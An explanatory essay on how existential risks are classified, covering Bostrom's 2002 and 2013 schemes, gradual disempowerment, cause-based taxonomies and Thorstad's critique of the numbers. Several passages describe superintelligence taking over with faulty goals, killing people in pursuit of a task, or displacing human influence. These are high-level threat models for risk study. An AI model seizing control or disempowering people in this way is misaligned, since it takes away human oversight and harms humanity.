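Experience of ordinary pandemics is a less useful guide to the worst ones. Doctors have learned from it to look for clusters of sick people, which would help against many new diseases. This would help much less in the "stealth" scenario described in *Extinction of the human species*, where a pathogen with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before causing symptoms. Trial and error works least well against dangers that have no smaller version, or whose smaller versions work differently.

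A more optimistic essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues that humanity is strong enough to recover from any mistake that might occur in the normal advance of science and technology. Humanity has recovered from its mistakes so far, but that is weaker evidence about technologies that could do much more damage than any earlier one.

### Global catastrophes, extinction and astronomical suffering

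A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. The Future of Humanity Institute said that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would qualify, while one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not. It saw no need to draw an exact line between the two. The Global Challenges Foundation uses a threshold of 10% of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe by the institute's standard but not by the foundation's.

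Existential risks are usually the most extreme global catastrophic risks, but counting deaths can miss some of them, such as a permanent halt to technology that killed nobody. Extinction risk is narrower than existential risk, although Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction. Extinction risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks, which may not involve extinction.

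Risks of astronomical suffering, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Bostrom's 2013 grid has no separate category for them. He says in a note that one could add a column for "hellish" severity, since under some theories of value, some conditions are much worse than death. He says one could also add a "cosmic" row for disasters that would prevent intelligent life from arising elsewhere in the reachable universe. He does not explore either possibility.

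Without an extra column for outcomes worse than extinction, painless extinction and the endless torture of billions of people fall into the same category. This matters when a policy would make one less likely but the other more likely. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but raise the chance of endless mass torture from 1% to 3%. The total existential risk from these two outcomes would fall from 11% to 8%, yet many people would reasonably reject the policy. An s-risk, or risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, also need not be existential, because some theories of value would count a future with an astronomical number of miserable lives as a success if it also contained far more happy ones.

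### How a recoverable disaster becomes existential

Bostrom's grids classify risks by their final outcome, which leaves open how a smaller disaster might lead to a larger one. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, largely accept his account of the outcomes to avoid. They object that researchers have concentrated on single events that could destroy humanity directly, and they propose to divide the risk into three parts:

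Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside threat. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is how far the hazard can reach that weakness. In a drought, for example, the hazard is the lack of rain, empty granaries are a vulnerability, and exposure depends on how many people rely on the failed harvest. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that people can reduce a risk even when they can do nothing about the hazard. It is little use for calculation, since its three parts have no agreed units.

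*Extinction of the human species* describes a "wildfire" scenario in which a pandemic disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement until civilisation collapses. The survivors might rebuild, but Bostrom gives some reasons why they might not: they might lack a resource that recovery depends on, the human gene pool might have deteriorated, or small groups might know how to bring down any civilisation, with no way to erase that knowledge.

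Suppose that a severe pandemic has a 40% chance of causing such breakdowns, that breakdowns have a 25% chance of leading to worldwide collapse, and that collapse has a 10% chance of being permanent. The pandemic then has a 1% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe. If all three chances double, the result is 8%. A single weakness, such as distrust of the authorities, could raise all three, because distrustful people may ignore a quarantine, hoard food when supplies run short, and refuse to cooperate in rebuilding.

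Separate disasters can also make each other worse. A nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly, according to *Extinction of the human species*, but it would badly damage the world's ability to respond to other disasters. Some precautions would help against several hazards. The Future of Humanity Institute notes that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars would all fill the atmosphere with soot and other particles, so large stores of food would be useful after any of them.

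Liu and colleagues warn that a remedy for one hazard may create another. AI surveillance could help governments stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or upset nuclear deterrence by revealing weapons that countries thought were safely hidden.

They suggest that indirect routes to catastrophe may be more likely than direct ones. There are certainly more indirect routes, but their longer chains of failures also give people more chances to intervene. People survive the early disasters in such a chain, so they can still learn from them by trial and error. In 2013 Bostrom thought that a major catastrophe short of an existential one might eventually win more support for prevention, though he called this the worst possible way to concentrate people's minds.

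## Bostrom's two classifications of existential risk

Bostrom has classified existential risks twice. In 2002 he divided them into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, names he took from T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. In 2013 he switched to plainer labels: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination.

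The 2002 classes depend on whether intelligent life survives and whether it reaches posthumanity, a society of greatly enhanced beings.

- Bang: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, either by accident or because someone intended it.
- Crunch: human life continues in some form but can never develop into posthumanity.
- Shriek: some form of posthumanity arrives, but it covers only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
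- Whimper: a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have disappeared or survive only in tiny amounts.

These definitions don't cover every way humanity could go extinct. If births fell below deaths everywhere and the last people died of old age five centuries from now, that extinction would fit none of the four classes, because no sudden disaster would have occurred and nobody would have become posthuman. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of fertility but leaves it off his list of bangs because he considers it too unlikely.

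### Bangs

Bostrom listed eleven bangs, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He offered the order as a starting point for discussion.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a simulation in which people are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("gray goo")
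7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

The first entry involves robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves using dirt or other organic matter. Anyone who released them could destroy the biosphere, because the robots might eat it, poison it or block out the sunlight. Bostrom thought such a robot would be considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against it. The technology would also be hard to regulate, since it needs no rare isotopes or large factories. He considered an accident less likely, because engineers could make the robots depend on a chemical not found in nature, or design them to stop working if they mutated. An arms race might leave engineers little room for these precautions.

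Nuclear war comes second, even though Bostrom was unsure whether it could kill everyone. He pointed out that future arsenals might be larger than those of the Cold War. The world already had about two thousand tons of plutonium, roughly ten times as much as its warheads contained.

The simulation entry rests on Bostrom's own argument that future civilisations with vast computing power might run many detailed simulations of their ancestors. Simulated people could then far outnumber the original ones, so anyone unable to tell the difference should take seriously the possibility of being simulated. Whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. Bostrom thought it would be dishonest to omit this possibility unless someone refuted the argument. Still, its place above superintelligence and engineered viruses depends entirely on a philosophical argument, while the entries around it at least involve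 known physics or biology.

Bostrom's example of badly programmed superintelligence is a machine that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He calls this a bang, which is odd because intelligent life from Earth survives in the machine, as it does in Torres's story of the extremist's copies. He also lists flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, where it fits better.

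The biological entry describes a virus that spreads unnoticed for a long time before killing most of the people it infects. A tyrant, a terrorist or a lunatic might make one on purpose. Bostrom also cites Australian researchers who accidentally created a strain of mousepox while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. The strain killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. For natural disease, he asks what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold.

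The physics disasters include experiments that create a small black hole, or that tip empty space into a lower-energy state and start a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light. Bostrom accepted that the best current theories seem to rule these out. He worried more about dangers no one had thought of yet, since physicists keep discovering strange phenomena. In the warming scenario, rising temperatures release more greenhouse gas, which causes further warming, as may have happened on Venus.

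Bostrom left out several other hazards as too unlikely to kill everyone, including supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, supervolcanoes, air pollution and loss of biodiversity. He ranked "something unforeseen" above asteroids, natural disease and global warming. In effect, he thought humanity was more likely to die from something nobody had imagined than from any one of those three.

### How the list has aged

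The two nanotechnology entries now look the most dated. *Extinction of the human species*, a review from 2025, still lists atomically precise manufacturing as proposed but not developed. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. The group thinks the bacteria would probably resist predators and get past the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. A self-copying organism that nothing in nature can stop would be much like Bostrom's robot, and such a threat now seems more likely to come from a biology laboratory than from a nanotechnology one.

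Superintelligence has moved up the ranking. In *The Precipice*, Ord attributes most of this century's existential risk to unaligned AI and much of the rest to engineered pandemics. Ranking runaway warming last still seems reasonable. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, although other researchers argue that scientists have hardly explored the worst cases.

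### Crunches

Bostrom considered a crunch much less likely than a bang. He listed five:

- resource depletion or ecological destruction
- a misguided world government, or another static social equilibrium, that stops technological progress
- "dysgenic" pressures
- technological arrest
- something unforeseen

Resource depletion would matter most after some other disaster, when survivors would need easily mined fuel and ores to rebuild. Good records of how things worked would help them. A world government that stops progress might grow out of a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. Bostrom compares it to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He notes that progress could also stop without such a government, since many societies have stood still or gone backwards for long periods. Technological arrest means the step to posthumanity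 is too hard.

Bostrom's case for the "dysgenic" entry is the weakest. He wrote that an advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to have fewer children. Over a very long time, humans might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He gave three reasons to discount the idea. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in ability. Parents might soon be able to choose genes associated with intelligence and health. Human evolution is also so slow that other developments would make the question irrelevant first.

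Critics, including Torres, have linked the entry to eugenics, the movement from which the word "dysgenic" comes. Its reasoning is also poor. People who study for longer often have fewer children and have them later, so the correlation Bostrom mentions could exist without any genetic difference. His second reason will not reassure anyone who objects to eugenics, because it replaces one form of genetic selection with another. His third reason is enough to justify removing the entry from the list. The word "dysgenic" does not appear in the 2013 classification, though Bostrom still counted a deteriorating gene pool among the possible obstacles to recovery.

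### Shrieks

The first of Bostrom's four shrieks begins with an upload, a mind copied from a brain into a computer. An upload could run faster than a brain and improve its own design, and each improvement would make the next one easier. If this happened suddenly, one upload might become vastly more intelligent than everyone else, take control and stop others from following. The future would then reflect one person's preferences. The second shriek is a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals. The third is a repressive world regime that allows only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain. A few people who controlled the first superintelligence might establish such a regime. The fourth is something unforeseen.

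Bostrom considered these scenarios fairly likely, but saw almost no chance of the kind of war often depicted in the media, between humans and robots of roughly human ability. He thought a machine far more intelligent than people was the greater danger.

### Whimpers

Bostrom lists three whimpers: evolution erodes what people value, an extraterrestrial civilisation destroys humanity, or something unforeseen happens. The alien attack counts as a whimper because he imagines it in the far future, when human civilisation would cover so much space that conquering it would take a long time. He leaves this risk for later generations to deal with.

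Bostrom presents his argument for the evolutionary whimper as suggestive, not as a proof. Evolution does not always produce more complex or more valuable forms of life. It changes humans slowly because a human generation takes at least about fifteen years, but uploads and other machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly. They could also redesign themselves before competition forced them to. A world full of such minds might therefore evolve very fast, and it would favour whatever was most productive. Play, art and friendship might waste resources there, and the most productive minds might not be conscious.

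Bostrom calls those who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists", and he distinguishes two ways they could lose. If hobbyists and pure workers each start with half of all resources, and the hobbyists' holdings grow by 9% per period while the workers' grow by 10%, then after 500 periods the hobbyists have only about 1% of the total, although they are far richer than when they began. This is a relative loss, and Bostrom says it counts as a whimper only if enough potential is lost with it. Property rights protect what the hobbyists have, but without them the workers could take it, and the hobbyists would die out.

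A tax on the workers might keep the hobbyists competitive, but any society that refused to impose it would outgrow the others. Bostrom therefore thinks the remedy may require a singleton, a single agency at the highest level of decision-making. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could allow many different independent groups within it. He also describes a related danger in which colonists race across space and use everything they find to send out more colonists.

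The argument's weakest assumption is that the traits people value will no longer be the ones that make them productive. Bostrom points out that play evolved because it was useful, and curiosity or cooperation might remain useful among machines. However, nothing guarantees this, and the competition might be impossible to stop once it had begun.

### Why technological maturity became the dividing line

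In 2013 Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity as the way to separate the classes. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. He expects that such a civilisation could settle space with self-copying probes, redesign human biology, and build computers able to run both emulated brains and artificial minds. It need not do any of this, as long as it could develop the technology quickly and easily.

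A society that could redesign its members but left them as they were would therefore be mature without being posthuman. If it ruled out change forever, it would count as a crunch under the 2002 scheme. Under the 2013 scheme, it has avoided stagnation and is then judged by how well it uses its abilities. The 2013 criterion is easier for people who dislike transhumanism to accept. Even so, *Extinction of the human species* reports a complaint by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that Bostrom's ideas of a desirable future owe much to transhumanism and that most people would probably not share them.

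Maturity also matters because, according to Bostrom, the danger probably falls once a civilisation reaches it safely. Few dangerous inventions would remain to be made. Colonies in space could survive a disaster on any one planet, and superintelligent advisers would help people foresee trouble. People alive now can do almost nothing to influence events after that point, except help humanity reach it in good condition.

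### The 2013 classes

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. It need not be sudden, so this class includes the slow decline in births that fit none of the 2002 classes.

Permanent stagnation means humanity survives but never becomes technologically mature. Bostrom divides it into three kinds. In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its technology and wealth and never regains them. In plateauing, progress stops somewhere around or above the present level, perhaps because a world regime uses constant surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to keep itself in power. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

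Recurrent collapse needs an unusual cause, one that is strong enough to destroy civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and that returns each time despite whatever people have learned. If each cycle had a 90% chance of leading to another, the pattern would have only about a 0.5% chance of continuing after fifty cycles. Bostrom adds that people today seem to be living in the first cycle. If history typically ran through ten cycles with similar populations, only one person in ten would live in the first. Living in the first cycle is at best weak evidence against such repetition, since somebody has to live in it.

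Extinction and stagnation overlap. If farmers lived on for a million years after a collapse and then died out without reaching technological maturity, their case would fit both classes. The classes differ mainly in how long people survive after losing their chance to reach maturity, and Bostrom sets no minimum time for stagnation.

Flawed realization means that humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It can achieve only a small part of the value that was possible, and this can't feasibly be corrected. In Bostrom's first version, unconsummated realization, humanity never puts its technology to good use. There might be vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could have been. In his second version, ephemeral realization, things go well at first but are bound to deteriorate. Humanity might reach technological maturity while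 divided into rival factions that can no longer unite, and war or competition might then gradually destroy what they have.

In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects but later loses them. Bostrom includes it mainly for completeness and thinks the main threat may be hostile aliens or, if we live in a simulation, whoever is running it. It differs from ephemeral realization in how good the prospects were at the start. Two mature civilisations could have histories that look identical, with both breaking into warring factions after a million years. If the breakup was almost certain for one but very unlikely for the other, the first is an ephemeral realization and the second a subsequent ruination.

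Bostrom also warns against judging a mature civilisation too early. It starts with one planet and perhaps part of a solar system, so he judges it by whether it will eventually use its resources well. He calls even a delay of several million years brief in this context.

### From the old classes to the new

Bostrom himself put several of the old scenarios into the new classes. The other placements in this table follow from his definitions.

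| 2002 scenario | 2013 class |
|---|---|
| Bangs that leave no intelligent life | Human extinction, if they come before maturity |
| Bang: superintelligence that kills everyone and survives | Flawed realization (unconsummated), if it becomes mature |
| Crunch: resource depletion | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) |
| Crunch: static world government | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) |
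| Crunch: "dysgenic" pressures | Permanent stagnation (plateauing or unrecovered collapse) |
| Crunch: technological arrest | Permanent stagnation (plateauing), or no catastrophe |
| No entry | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) |
| Shriek: upload, flawed superintelligence or repressive regime | Flawed realization (unconsummated) |
| Whimper: evolution or a colonisation race | Flawed realization (ephemeral) |
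| Whimper: extraterrestrial attack | Subsequent ruination |

The catch-all entries could go anywhere. Technological arrest has two possible places because maturity depends on what is feasible. If the laws of nature make posthumanity impossible, a civilisation that has done everything possible is already mature. Its position would be a crunch in the 2002 scheme but may be a success in the 2013 scheme.

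The scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone also changes class between the two classifications. Bostrom says in a note that a sufficiently powerful civilisation of superintelligent machines would count as technologically mature. The best-known story about AI causing human extinction can therefore fall outside the class called "human extinction". This follows from defining humanity as intelligent life from Earth, but it is likely to mislead anyone who reads only the class names.

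### Four cases in both schemes

A stable world tyranny is a crunch if it prevents posthumanity and a shriek if it governs a posthuman world badly. The 2013 scheme similarly distinguishes plateauing from unconsummated realization. A regime that bans research for ten thousand years, then reaches technological maturity while remaining just as oppressive, moves from plateauing to unconsummated realization, though its subjects might notice little difference.

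In Bostrom's main example of unconsummated realization, machines replace biological minds and build a rich, capable civilisation, but they lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy it. In the 2002 scheme, this would be a shriek if the machines were never conscious, and a whimper if competition gradually removed their consciousness.

A nuclear war that kills everyone is a bang in the old scheme and human extinction in the new one. If there are survivors but they never rebuild, the war is a crunch in the old scheme and an unrecovered collapse in the new one. If they rebuild but destroy themselves in the same way each time, the outcome is still a crunch in the old scheme, while the new one has a category for the repeated cycle. If they recover fully, the war falls outside both schemes.

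The fourth case, a slow loss of human influence to AI systems, is harder to classify because researchers describe two different versions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" AI catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative version, AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and unemployment each do limited damage, but they worsen one another and together weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. For example, a country might survive an attack on its power grid if people trust the authorities but start to break down if they don't.

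Kasirzadeh treats Bostrom as a representative of the decisive view. This is fair for most of Bostrom's AI scenarios, but his evolutionary whimper is gradual. His 2002 scheme covers slow decline before posthumanity in much less detail. If people survived Kasirzadeh's scenario, it would end as a crunch in the 2002 scheme, or an unrecovered collapse in the 2013 one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards who might refuse an order. If AI systems do these jobs better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use them, and people lose their bargaining power even if no AI system plans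 a takeover. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues expect attempts to fix one part of the problem to worsen another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food. Bostrom's hobbyists lose in the same two ways, but here humans take the hobbyists' place, and the process could start with ordinary companies buying software.

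By Bostrom's 2002 definitions, this outcome is a whimper if the AI systems count as a posthuman civilisation and a crunch if they don't. In his 2013 scheme, even if every human died, it would be a flawed realization if the systems reached technological maturity but did little of value with it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both Kasirzadeh's scenario and Kulveit and colleagues', one harm feeds another with almost no resistance. Jedlička expects people to organise, pass laws and perhaps fight over AI well before it has displaced them, because they respond to what they think is coming, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. These conflicts could themselves be highly disruptive.

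Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Both sides may be right about different periods. Workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders while employers and governments still need them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about where human influence comes from, resistance has a much better chance early than later, when the harm is more obvious.

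### When the class depends on a value judgement

Bostrom's definition of existential risk involves a value judgement only for flawed realization and subsequent ruination, since he defines the other two classes in purely descriptive terms. People can therefore agree on every fact about a future and still classify it differently. For example, Bostrom writes in a note that if helping suffering wild animals is an important value, a mature civilisation that never did so could count as a flawed realization. Someone who sees no duty to wild animals might consider the same civilisation a great success.

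Bostrom responds, as in the genie example, by treating doubt about values like doubt about facts. If people are unsure whether an outcome would be bad but sure that it would not be good, they have reason to avoid it. His example is a loss of biodiversity that affects nobody. The same reasoning applies to the machines without consciousness if everyone agrees that a civilisation with no conscious beings has no value.

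People could disagree about whether gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues regard permanent disempowerment as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources to their own ends. But if the AI systems were conscious and flourishing, someone who counts every mind equally might think the future had gone well. The rule for uncertain values would not resolve this disagreement, because neither side could say that the outcome was certainly not good.

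Dropping the last two classes would avoid such disputes but would also exclude a permanent world tyranny with advanced technology, which nearly everyone would want on the list. The value judgement is therefore worth keeping, but anyone who publishes an estimate of total existential risk should state which futures they count as flawed.

### Sorting by cause instead of outcome

Another objection is that the classifications give little help to people trying to prevent a catastrophe. Liu and colleagues point out that Bostrom does not separate existential risks by source or complexity. An asteroid and an engineered virus can both cause extinction, but preventing an asteroid impact takes telescopes and rockets, while preventing extinction from a virus takes laboratory rules and vaccines. A single cause, such as nuclear war or superintelligence, can also lead to several outcomes.

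Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose sorting scenarios by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. A critical system is anything whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form, from the chemistry of cells to the food supply. Failures can spread through air and water, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, including viruses, computer worms and ideas.

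When a large asteroid hits, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight, so the food system fails. People fail to prevent the disaster because they have no way to deflect the asteroid. Super-eruptions and nuclear wars could also darken the sky, so Avin and colleagues conclude that ways of producing food without sunlight deserve more attention than someone studying only one of these dangers would give them. Bostrom's 2002 list doesn't show this connection, since it puts nuclear war second and asteroids tenth and leaves out supervolcanoes.

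The third question, about failures of prevention, can separate disasters that have the same medical effects. A pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, or because a laboratory let a virus escape. The escape could involve a careless worker, too few staff or weak international monitoring, and each needs a different remedy. Avin and colleagues give the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident as a smaller example, because the authorities supervising Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. They chart eight scenarios by critical system and method of spread, but leave failures of prevention for later work because including them would split each scenario into many more.

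In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg offer a simpler version based on the stages of a disaster. People can prevent a disaster from starting, respond before it becomes global, or survive it once it has. If each defence independently stopped nine disasters out of ten, only one in a thousand would cause extinction.

Both approaches work best for disasters that kill people. A tyranny might keep everyone fed and healthy forever, so no system that people need for survival would fail. Gradual disempowerment may also have no clear starting point at which to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) deals with this case by sorting AI dangers by features such as whether anyone intends the harm, how many agents take part and whether events follow a simple sequence. It classifies gradual loss of control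 as unintentional, involving many agents and following no simple sequence. In one pathway, AI displaces human labour until people can't afford what they need to live, so prevention largely means managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still support themselves.

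## How much would be lost

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far bigger. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, so the survivors of the first war might still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

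With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. Parfit's answer therefore depends on the people who would never be born, and in 2013 Bostrom tried to estimate how many there would be.

### Counting the lives

Bostrom's argument needs five premises:

1. A person's life usually has positive value, and two similar lives have twice the value of one.
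2. This value doesn't depend on when the person lives, or on whether the person exists yet.
3. Humanity could have an enormous number of descendants.
4. People acting for humanity's sake should compare actions by their expected value.
5. People can reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe at least slightly, and a humanity that escaped it would probably go on to have most of those descendants.

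Bostrom presents the first two as simplifications. His most cautious version of the third ignores space travel and assumes that Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, each living for a century:

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 100 years per life = 10^16 lives

One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^-8, so reducing the risk by that much is worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or 100 million. The 2013 paper correctly gives this figure as a hundred times the value of a million lives. *Existential Risks FAQ* (Bostrom, 2013) starts from the same premises but arrives at ten times the value of a billion lives, which is a hundred times too high.

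The number grows if humanity leaves Earth. Bostrom puts the minimum for biological humans in the reachable universe at 10^34 years of life. For minds running on computers he gives 10^54 years, or 10^52 lives of a century each. That estimate comes from his paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which also compares the cost of extinction with the cost of settling space later. Bostrom then gives the 10^52 figure only a 1% chance of being right and considers a risk reduction of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20:

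10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives

The paper and the FAQ both say that this reduction is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. That figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. The mistake understates Bostrom's case, and neither slip affects his conclusion. But they show how little intuition helps with numbers this large, since a result can be wrong by ten zeros and still look plausible.

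Bostrom says one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. On the cautious estimate this is an exaggeration, because it takes a reduction of one in ten million to match a billion lives. He adds that saving a billion people would also change existential risk, for better or worse, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. This makes ordinary charity hard to evaluate, and efforts to reduce existential risk have the same problem because they have side effects too. The FAQ says that mapping more asteroids might do more good than conventional charity, but that this isn't obvious, because charity may affect the chance of war or the speed of technological change.

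### Maxipok and maximin

These numbers lead Bostrom to a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a guide to priorities when acting for humanity as a whole, and says it does not hold absolutely because people have other moral aims.

Maxipok sounds like maximin, an older rule for choosing the action with the best worst case, but the two can favor opposite choices. Suppose a government can either spend its money on a festival, leaving a 10% risk of extinction, or spend it on protection that lowers the risk to 5%. Extinction is the worst case either way, and people would be better off if they had the festival first, so maximin favors the festival. Maxipok favors the protection because it lowers the risk. Bostrom points out that the risk can never be zero, since a change in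 the state of empty space that began in a distant galaxy could destroy Earth at any moment. Under maximin, people should therefore always act as if extinction were imminent, which he considers implausible.

### If the danger continues

The fifth premise is the most vulnerable. The figure of 10^16 lives depends on humanity lasting the full billion years once it escapes a catastrophe. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the danger may return every century.

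A simple model shows why this matters. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes it from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose that every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity then has a chance of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of centuries that humanity will survive:

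(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

When the risk per century, r, is small, humanity has about 1/r more centuries on average. The average is 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1% and four at a risk of 20%.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it secures this century plus an average of (1 − r)/r more, or 1/r centuries in total. The gain is therefore f × r × 1/r, or f centuries. Because r cancels out, halving the risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life.

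For a reduction of a fixed size, such as Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, a high continuing risk makes the reduction worth less. The table applies the model to his population of a billion:

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives | Lives gained by Bostrom's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 billion | 50 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 billion | 10,000 |
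| None after this century | 10 million, if humanity survives this one | 10^16, on the same condition | 100 million |

This result is surprising because people usually argue for protection by saying that the danger is great. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's 2022 paper, explains it with an example. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but will have a long and happy life if they survive, should spend a lot on surviving it. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

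Thorstad also objects that Bostrom's "mere one millionth of one percentage point" would require an enormous change. To have even that small a chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to reduce its existential risk to about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6). Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's figure at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. Thorstad is right if Bostrom means the chance of surviving the whole billion years. If Bostrom means a reduction in this century's risk alone, the change is tiny, but its value depends on what happens in later centuries.

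Thorstad also corrects an estimate of the value of reducing a single danger. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had considered a $250 billion programme that reduced the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. On their most favourable figures, it cost 12.5 cents for each year of human life saved. But people saved from a pandemic may die in some other catastrophe. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, the cost rises to $50. If the programme affects only this century, it rises to $250. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life saved.

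Even if the future gets better over time, reducing risk is worth much less when the risk per century is high. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about five million present centuries when the risk is 0.02% per century, but only 4.5 when it is 20%.

### Whether the danger will pass

Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the risk falling soon. Thorstad calls this assumption the time of perils hypothesis, using a phrase from Carl Sagan. If humanity faces a 20% risk in each of the next two centuries and a 0.01% risk in every century after that, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 times as much as the present century. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same reduction is worth only a tenth as much as the present century.

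*High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none convincing. Humanity might become wiser, but the people who say so give few details. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do on the environment, but the economic model behind this idea assumes that consumption creates the danger, while most of the feared risks come from technology. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

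The paper leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single agency that can manage the remaining risks. This is a serious omission in a reply to Bostrom, who expects superintelligent advice to help make a technologically mature civilisation safer.

Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replies that reducing risk can be very valuable even if the hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose it has a 1% chance of being true, and that if it is true humanity gets its full billion years. Bostrom's small reduction is then worth about a million lives, compared with 50 if the risk stays at 20% forever. The possibility of lasting safety makes up most of the total unless its probability is below about one in two million. Arguments about the coming centuries can hardly justify that much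 confidence that safety won't come. Thorstad's corrections show that Bostrom's figures are far too high for anyone who doubts that it will, but they don't show that the value of reducing risk is modest.

### How many people there would be

Thorstad also questions whether there would be a billion people in every century. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears have calculated that if women have an average of 1.66 children, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. With 30 billion future people, Bostrom's reduction in risk is worth 300 lives.

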